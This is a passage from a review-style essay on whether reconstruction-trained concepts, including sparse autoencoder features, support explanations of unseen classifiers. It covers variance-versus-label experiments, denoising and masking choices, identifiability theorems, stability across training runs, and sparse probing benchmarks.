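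Real datasets fall between these extremes, so Balestriero and LeCun also score the $K$ directions with the most pixel variance, from 0 to 1, by how much of the labels' structure they can account for. For images without backgrounds, the score was high even when $K$ was only 20% of the number of pixel values. It was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but a tenth as many classes. For TinyImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, the score rose only in proportion to $K$, so reaching 1 would require $K$ to equal the number of pixel values.

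They then tested a nonlinear classifier, a small ResNet. They projected the TinyImageNet pictures onto the directions that hold the top 90% of pixel variance, and trained and tested the ResNet on the results. It reached 45% accuracy, compared with 55% when they instead kept the directions that hold the bottom 20%. The first set of pictures looks like blurred patches of colour, while the second preserves edges and outlines.

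The experiment shows that a reconstruction which captures 90% of the variance can lack much of the information a classifier needs. It does not show that a few low-variance concepts would beat the same number of high-variance ones, because the two reconstructions use very different numbers of directions. Variance falls off very quickly from one direction to the next in natural images, so the bottom 20% of the variance must be spread over far more directions than the top 90%.

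In a further experiment, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They trained one of each pair only to reconstruct the images and the other with an added classification loss. Both reconstructed the training and test images equally well, but the accuracy of a linear classifier using their internal values ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The difference remained with a nonlinear classifier.

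The extra signal improved the representation without worsening reconstruction, which can be taken as support for adding classifiers to the training, as Pan and colleagues do. But the signal came from the same labels used in the test. It would not give the same help with an unseen classifier that depends on something else, and the reconstruction error would not show what was missing.

The exception for images without backgrounds matters for much of the evidence on concept learning. One dataset in that group consists of handwritten Arabic digits, where nearly all the pixel variance comes from the strokes that define the class. SurroCBM's tests also used digits on a plain background. A method that relies on reconstruction should do well on such images but may do much worse on photographs, where backgrounds account for much of the variance.

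### Changing the reconstruction task

These results concern decoders that rebuild the same image the encoder received. In denoising, as in Dubois and colleagues' VIC, the decoder instead rebuilds the original from an altered copy. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for linear models, adding equally strong Gaussian noise to every pixel does not affect any later task, because it leaves the order of the directions unchanged. Hiding parts of the image brought reconstruction and classification closer together on CIFAR-100, but most masks did harm on the Arabic digits, where the two already agreed.

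In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out when denoising is a better choice than joint embedding, which includes methods such as DINO that match altered views of an input instead of rebuilding it. In their linear model, some features matter and the rest are noise. Both methods can learn to ignore the noise if the alterations disturb it strongly enough. Otherwise, even unlimited data will not help them, whereas a model trained on labels can overcome the problem with enough examples.

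Their formulas give the amount of noise each method needs to learn $x_2$ in the 99-to-1 example, assuming that $x_2$ is the feature that matters and the alterations add noise only to $x_1$. A denoising autoencoder with one concept learns $x_2$ instead of $x_1$ only when the variance of the added noise exceeds 9,702, which is 98 times the variance of $x_1$. Joint embedding learns $x_2$ as soon as there is any noise on $x_1$. If the irrelevant feature has less variance than the important one, reconstruction finds the right feature without any alterations, so it is the safer method in that case.

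Van Assel and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks. As they increased the severity of pixelation, noise and blur in ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for a masked autoencoder (MAE), compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, two joint-embedding methods. DINO used the same architecture as the MAE, but BYOL used a different one.

Both approaches require someone to decide what to disturb, which is the same as choosing a family of classifiers that ignore whatever is disturbed. In *From Pixels to Components*, Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025) tried to find a better general-purpose disturbance. A standard masked autoencoder hides square patches of the image. If the patches cover the whole object, the model can't predict it from what remains visible, and if they cover only background, the model can fill them in from nearby colours. The researchers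 therefore hid a random selection of principal components, each of which extends over the whole image, and trained the model to predict these from the rest.

Linear classifiers trained on the resulting representations were more accurate, as the table shows. The researchers tuned the amount hidden for each dataset in the first two columns of figures and chose it at random in the last two.

| Dataset | Patches, tuned | Components, tuned | Patches, random | Components, random |
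|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.7% | 59.0% | 41.9% | 44.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 15.5% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 16.9% |
| Blood cells | 78.6% | 95.5% | 83.2% | 90.0% |

The last two columns are more relevant here because tuning used labels from the task itself, which nobody has for an unseen classifier. The advantage remains in those columns, but it is small for CIFAR-10. When the researchers let the whole network adapt to the task, the gap between the two kinds of masking mostly shrank.

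The best evidence on the other side is *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares Pixio, a masked autoencoder trained on two billion web images, with DINOv3, a leading joint-embedding model of similar size. With both encoders frozen, Pixio's error in estimating the depth of indoor scenes was 0.268, and DINOv3's was 0.320. Pixio was also generally better at reconstructing scenes in three dimensions and about as good at dividing images into labelled regions. It was worse at classifying ImageNet photographs with a linear head, though DINOv3's training data included those photographs.

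Small changes to the training task had large effects. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the encoder's design the same but made the decoder four times as deep. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures by comparing them with those whose representations were most similar rose from 35.3% to 55.8%. Hiding blocks of four patches instead of single ones raised accuracy by 19 percentage points. They suspect that a weak decoder makes the encoder use its later layers to reconstruct fine detail. An even larger decoder gave poor results, perhaps because it took over work that the encoder should do.

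Pixio is a counterexample to any general claim that learning from pixels produces useless features. It also fits the account of Balestriero and LeCun, who expect that an encoder with enough capacity will keep both the high-variance and the low-variance information. Pixio's encoder has a great deal of capacity. It outputs about 328,000 numbers for a 256 × 256 pixel image, which has about 197,000 colour values. A set of concepts that people can read has perhaps a few dozen. With so few, some information must be left out, and the reconstruction loss determines which.

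### When the head is too simple

Exact recovery would remove that choice, but it guarantees only that some head exists. An explanation needs a head that people can follow, such as a short list of weights or a small decision tree.

Parity is a standard hard case. Suppose ten independent yes-or-no concepts, each present half the time, determine the input exactly, and a classifier accepts an input if an odd number of them are present. As in Yeh and colleagues' example, leaving out any one concept makes the others useless for predicting the classifier's output. A tree that checks one concept at a time is therefore right half the time unless it checks all ten, which takes 1,024 leaves. A linear head also fails, because parity is uncorrelated with each concept, so the weighted sum with the lowest squared error gives every concept a weight of zero.

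A different kind of head may find the same task easy. If each node can compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as in SurroCBM's trees, ten nodes are enough to count the concepts that are present. (SurroCBM's low score on digit sums may still be partly due to its trees.)

Changing the concepts can also make a classifier easier to explain, but only by making another one harder. If we replace the tenth concept with the parity of all ten, the new set still recovers every input, and one check is enough to explain the parity classifier. But a classifier that depends only on the original tenth concept is now as hard to explain as parity was before.

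No choice of ten yes-or-no concepts lets small decision trees explain every classifier. A tree of depth three has seven nodes, each testing one of the ten concepts, and eight leaves, each assigning one of two classes, so there are at most $10^7\times 2^8$ such trees, or about 2.6 billion. The 1,024 possible inputs allow $2^{1024}$ classifiers, a number with 309 digits, so small trees can explain only a minute fraction of them. Whether that fraction includes the classifiers people want to explain depends on which concepts the method has learned, as well as on how much information they retain.

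The same problem arises with linear heads. Rotating the concepts leaves the reconstruction unchanged but can make a simple rule depend on several concepts, as in the example of circles of varying size and brightness. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes this effect in linear autoencoders. The effect can be much stronger when there are more concepts. Suppose a classifier depends on the sign of one of 100 independent Gaussian concepts with equal variance, and a rotation spreads that concept evenly over 100 new ones. A linear head can still reproduce the classifier perfectly using all 100, but any one of them alone predicts the class correctly only about 53% of the time, so an explanation limited to a few concepts will fail.

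### When the data change

A new classifier often comes with new data, such as X-rays from another hospital. The inequality of Kůr and colleagues uses errors averaged over one distribution of inputs, and the average can be small even when the error on rare inputs is large. Suppose 1% of a hospital's X-rays show a metal implant, and the concepts reconstruct everything except the implants. If the squared error is 100 on each X-ray with an implant and zero on the others, the average is 1. At a clinic where half the X-rays show an implant, the same concept map and decoder have an average squared error of 50.

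If no kind of input becomes more than $r$ times as common, the mean squared error can grow at most $r$-fold, and here $r$ is 50. No such limit exists if the new data include inputs that never occurred in the old data.

Concepts that reconstruct the old data exactly can still fail when new data is added. Suppose a collection contains only red squares and blue circles. A single yes-or-no concept that distinguishes them is enough to reconstruct both perfectly and to support every classifier on that collection. Now suppose blue squares are added. If the concept encodes colour, the decoder reconstructs each blue square as a blue circle, with a squared error of about 430, and no head using only this concept can distinguish blue squares from blue circles.

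A sharp rise in the reconstruction error like this one is a useful warning, as with GlanceNets' check for unfamiliar images. The absence of a rise is less informative, because a property with little variance can become important to a classifier without affecting the error much.

Learned features can also fail on new combinations of familiar properties. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests classifiers on combinations of hidden variables that were absent from their training data. The individual features of a sparse autoencoder failed to isolate the label on these inputs, but methods that work out a new sparse code for each input isolated it almost perfectly. When these methods had to use the autoencoder's incorrect choice of active features and could re-estimate only the strengths, the match with the true variables got worse.

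## Evidence from sparse autoencoders

When reconstruction yields poor concepts, the concept set may be too small, and better reconstruction might yield more trustworthy concepts. Researchers have tested this mostly on sparse autoencoders, which use thousands of concepts instead of a few dozen, so they can reconstruct much more of the data.

A sparse autoencoder works on the activations of one layer of a network. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, each layer represents a word or part of a word as an activation $x$ of 768 numbers. A typical concept map multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix to get scores for 4,096 concepts, keeps the 40 highest and sets the rest to zero. Each concept $j$ also has a direction $d_j$, a learned list of 768 numbers. The decoder multiplies the directions of the active concepts by their values $z_j$ and adds them up:

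$$\hat x=b+\sum_{j\ \text{active}} z_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a learned constant, and the directions together form the dictionary. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat x$. This design is called TopK. An older design, ReLU, lets the number of active concepts vary and penalises the sum of their values.

A sparse autoencoder's decoder reconstructs the activation, not the text. The inequality in the previous section therefore applies to other heads on the same layer, but not to a separate network that takes the text as input.

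### One dictionary, several sets of concept values

Nobody knows the true concepts inside a language model, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* uses the definition of identifiability from the first section, agreement between independent training runs. If $C$ and $C'$ are the concept maps from two such runs, and $D$ and $D'$ their dictionaries, some matrix $\Pi$, which only reorders concepts and flips their signs, must satisfy

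$$\lVert C(x)-\Pi C'(x)\rVert\le\epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert D-D'\Pi^\top\rVert\le\epsilon_D$$

for small $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$ and almost every input.

The definition has two parts because agreement on the dictionary does not ensure agreement on the values. The paper proves that, for some dictionaries, every concept map has an equally accurate alternative that activates different concepts on some inputs.

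For example, suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and allows two active concepts at a time. The activation (10, 11) is 10 times the first direction plus 11 times the second. It is also 5 times the third plus 10 times the fourth. Both descriptions are exact and equally sparse, but they have no active concept in common. Two models can therefore explain the same input differently even when they have the same concepts, unlike in the earlier rotation example, where their concepts differed.

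Low error does give near-uniqueness under further conditions. The main one is that concepts active on any two inputs must point in sufficiently different directions. If $z$ is any list of values for those concepts, with zeros elsewhere, then for some $\delta$ below 1,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

The four directions fail this test because subtracting one description of (10, 11) from the other gives the values 10, 11, −5 and −10, which the decoder turns into zero. The condition rules out such cancellations.

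The concepts must also occur in enough different combinations. For every concept, there must be two inputs that share that active concept and no other, so no two concepts can always appear together. The concepts' values must vary enough too. If these conditions hold and the reconstruction error is small on every input, the two runs approximately agree on both the dictionary and the values, and the remaining difference shrinks to zero as the error does.

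The researchers found a gap in their proof while checking it with Lean, a program that checks proofs, and strengthened the requirement that values vary. Lean has verified the resulting bounds, but not the step that derives the required variety from the distribution of the data.

The theorem applies only when the reconstruction error is very small. For activations scaled to length 1 and 40 active concepts, the researchers' formula requires an error below about 0.007 on every input, even if all the active concepts are perpendicular. Their best model on synthetic data had a mean squared error of 0.001, or a typical error of about 0.03. On Pythia-160M, the lowest mean squared error was 0.148, or a typical error of about 0.38. The theorem explains why low error can help, but it does not cover any of these trained models.

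### When lower error brought less agreement

The experiments started from a standard TopK autoencoder and added three changes in turn. One allowed negative concept values. Another penalised overlapping directions among concepts likely to be active together. The last replaced the single-step concept map with one that refines the concept values over five steps. The researchers trained each version several times, matched the concepts of each pair of runs, and measured their overlap as the number of concepts active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

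| Design | Synthetic, error | Synthetic, overlap | Pythia-160M, error | Pythia-160M, overlap | DINOv2, error | DINOv2, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.519 |
| With negative values | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.524 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| With five-step map | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.356 |

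On synthetic data generated from 4,096 random directions, the method with the best reconstruction was also by far the most stable. The relationship was nearly reversed on the two real networks, Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, where the five-step map had both the lowest error and the lowest overlap between runs. With 40 active concepts, an overlap of 0.375 means that two runs share about 22 of them on a typical input, and 0.631 means that they share about 31.

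Four designs are too few to show that low error causes disagreement. The researchers suspect that the five-step map is expressive enough but that training reaches different solutions in different runs. Still, at least among these designs, reconstruction error cannot be used to choose the more reproducible model.

A further test on the synthetic data traced part of the problem to the concept map. Dictionaries from the version with negative values had an average similarity of 0.935 between runs, but the overlap was only 0.487. When the researchers kept those dictionaries but computed the values with a standard search algorithm, the overlap rose to 0.914. On Pythia-160M, the same algorithm lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398, so a better search does not always help.

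Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *SynthSAEBench* that an autoencoder can reduce reconstruction error without learning the true concepts. They generated synthetic activations from known concepts that were correlated and arranged in hierarchies. On this data, an autoencoder with a more expressive way of choosing its active concepts reduced the error by exploiting interference between overlapping directions.

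### The dispute over stability

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose varied only the random starting point between runs. They counted a concept as shared if it had the same counterpart whether they matched the runs by their concept maps or by their dictionaries, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. On Pythia-160M, 42% of about 32,000 concepts were shared. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% of 131,000 concepts were shared.

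Some of the unshared concepts were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A user with only the second autoencoder might never learn that the network represents those abbreviated names. With nine runs, about 35% of an autoencoder's concepts still appeared in none of the others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's set of concepts is one useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the network really uses.

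Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Position*, which urges researchers to prioritize consistency. They found that matched directions had an average similarity of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M.

The two figures conflict less than they seem to. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and half 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used half as many concepts, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, and they compared only dictionaries, not active concepts. The TopK model in the table above had a dictionary similarity of 0.813, close to theirs, but an overlap in active concepts of only 0.398.

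Song and colleagues found that TopK was among the most consistent designs and that the standard ReLU design was less consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. The two studies used different layers, networks and training settings, so neither ranking necessarily holds in general.

A lower reconstruction error does not always mean that an autoencoder has learned more accurate concepts. In a TopK autoencoder, the error keeps falling as more concepts are allowed to be active, but Song and colleagues found that agreement with the true concepts in synthetic data peaks at an intermediate number. The model cannot represent the input properly if too few concepts are active, while several choices of concepts work equally well if too many are.

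But disagreement between runs does not always mean that the concepts are wrong. When Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 concepts for data with only 80 true ones, its average match with the true concepts was 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Because the autoencoder had more concepts than it needed, different runs could represent the same true concept with different near-duplicates.

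Rare concepts are the least reliable. On Pythia-160M, the average similarity was 0.514 for the rarest group and 0.964 for the most common. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model. Most concepts reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. The unstable concepts were active less than half as often as the stable ones and more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing unstable concepts harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable ones were removed.

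The unstable concepts changed from run to run, but together they covered largely the same directions. Each run apparently produced different axes for the same region, as in the rotation example. Every run may therefore preserve the information a new classifier needs, but an explanation in terms of individual concepts would change between runs. The weak effect of these concepts on GPT-2's predictions doesn't justify ignoring them, because another classifier could depend on the punctuation or word fragment that GPT-2 hardly uses.

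### Concepts that form curves

Some properties may not correspond to a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a loop and colours on a curved surface. These shapes, which they call manifolds, affect what the model does. Gradually moving an activation from the typical position of "Wednesday" to that of "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly.

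When the activations for different days form a flat loop, an autoencoder can represent the loop with a few concepts that span its plane, all of them active for every day. It can also cover the loop with local detectors, each active for one or two days. Both arrangements can reconstruct the activations accurately, and there are many ways to place the detectors. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason separate training runs produce different concepts.

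They looked for the compact arrangement in five autoencoder designs, using only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. They added concepts one at a time and measured how well each set rebuilt a given shape. Accuracy kept improving well beyond the number of concepts enough to span the shape, because the autoencoders had spread each shape over many partly redundant concepts. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some concepts that responded to the last digit, activating every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

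Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures a shape compactly if reconstruction error is low, the directions overlap little, and a group of exactly the right size spans the shape. Existing training methods reward only reconstruction and sparsity, so they don't ensure the other two conditions.

The arrangement of concepts affects how easily they explain a new classifier. Suppose one autoencoder has a single concept for temperature and another has ten detectors for narrow ranges. Explaining a classifier that accepts descriptions of hot days takes one concept from the first autoencoder but several from the second. Explaining one that accepts only mild days may take just one of the ten detectors, but with the single concept it takes both a lower and an upper limit. A user could not tell from the reconstruction error which autoencoder suits the classifier.

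### What the decoder leaves out

Even large sparse autoencoders do not rebuild activations exactly. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the remaining error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the activation predicted about half of the error, although the share varied from 15% to 72% between autoencoders, so the error is not just random noise. The researchers infer that the autoencoders largely miss whole groups of directions.

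A larger dictionary helps only up to a point. Large and small autoencoders had high error on mostly the same words. In the middle layers, the part of the error that a linear function could not predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active concepts did not change. Engels and colleagues extrapolate that this part would remain even in much larger autoencoders.

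The missing part affects the network's outputs. Engels and colleagues found that inserting either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error into the network worsened its next-word predictions, roughly in proportion to that part's size. They also cite Gurnee's earlier finding that replacing activations with their reconstructions does more damage than random changes of the same size. Later researchers found that this difference disappears when the comparison uses changes that point from one real activation towards another. Reconstruction errors therefore damage the network's predictions, but perhaps no more than other realistic changes do.

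The predictable half of the error is more worrying for an unseen classifier because it is a linear function of the activation, so a simple head on the same layer could use it directly. An explanation built from the autoencoder's concepts would then miss part of the reason for the decision, unless other concepts carried the same information. Reducing this part of the error is therefore an improvement, whatever the effect on stability.

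### Is low error necessary?

In *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability research, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that low reconstruction error and sparsity are necessary but not sufficient for identifying a concept. As in the rotation example, mixing the concepts in a way the decoder can undo leaves the error unchanged. Requiring sparsity excludes many such mixtures, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can still score about equally well. They recommend checking whether the data vary in the ways a uniqueness theorem requires.

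The experiments support the claim that low reconstruction error is not sufficient for recovering concepts, but calling it necessary is too strong for a single concept. Rajendran and colleagues recovered four concepts without a decoder, although those four could not have rebuilt the data. Low error is necessary for recovering every concept that contributes to an activation, which many users of sparse autoencoders hope to do.

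Joshi and colleagues also propose that different uses need different degrees of agreement between solutions. For yes-or-no classification, the two sets of concept values need only be related by an invertible linear transformation plus a constant shift, because a linear head can then draw the same boundary with either set. Editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual concepts to match. By this standard, two autoencoders with very different dictionaries could support the same unseen classifiers equally well, but explanations that name their concepts could still give different reasons for the same decision.

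### Tests with new classifiers

The comparisons of dictionaries and active concepts provide evidence only about stability. Evidence about unseen classifiers comes mainly from sparse probing, a test in the sparse autoencoder benchmark *SAEBench* (2025). The test trains a simple classifier to recognise an attribute of a text from a few concept values. The attribute plays no part in training the autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives language and profession as examples.

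*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* applied this test to its four Pythia-160M designs. All four recognised new attributes with between 90.6% and 90.9% accuracy, even though their reconstruction errors ranged from 0.148 to 0.179 and their overlaps from 0.375 to 0.631. The design with the lowest error best preserved Pythia's own next-word predictions. But it did worst on a test that removes a misleading correlation from a classifier by switching off the concepts responsible, scoring 0.293 compared with 0.381 for ordinary TopK.

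Small differences on these tests deserve little weight. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider benchmarks based on language models too noisy to distinguish improvements in design.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the design. They compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2.2% of the concepts closely matched the reference after 5 million activations, and 28.9% after 50 million. The reconstruction was already close to the reference's by 50 million activations, and often much earlier.

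Accuracy in sparse probing with a single concept also stayed fairly close to the reference, though not always as close as reconstruction did. In one ReLU autoencoder, accuracy was 75.6% with 5 million activations and 80.5% with 500 million. In another, with fewer active concepts, it was 79.1% and 80.8%. Most of the information needed to recognise new attributes was therefore available before the concepts had stabilised.

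Ghosh and colleagues also found that the choice of training data could improve explanations while making reconstruction worse. Training on activations selected to differ as much as possible from one another gave a higher reconstruction error than training on a random selection. But in 79% of comparisons, a language model's descriptions of the resulting concepts better predicted when those concepts would be active.

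*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting both reconstruction error and stability across runs, and testing whether switching a concept on or off has the expected effect.

Sparse probing is still an incomplete test of explanations for unseen classifiers. It measures whether a new head can predict a label from the concepts, whereas a surrogate model has to reproduce another classifier's decisions, including its mistakes. The new head also receives only the information that the chosen layer retains. A better test would take several trained classifiers that use the same layer, explain each with autoencoders from different runs, and measure how well the explanations reproduce the classifier's decisions and whether they use the same concepts across runs.
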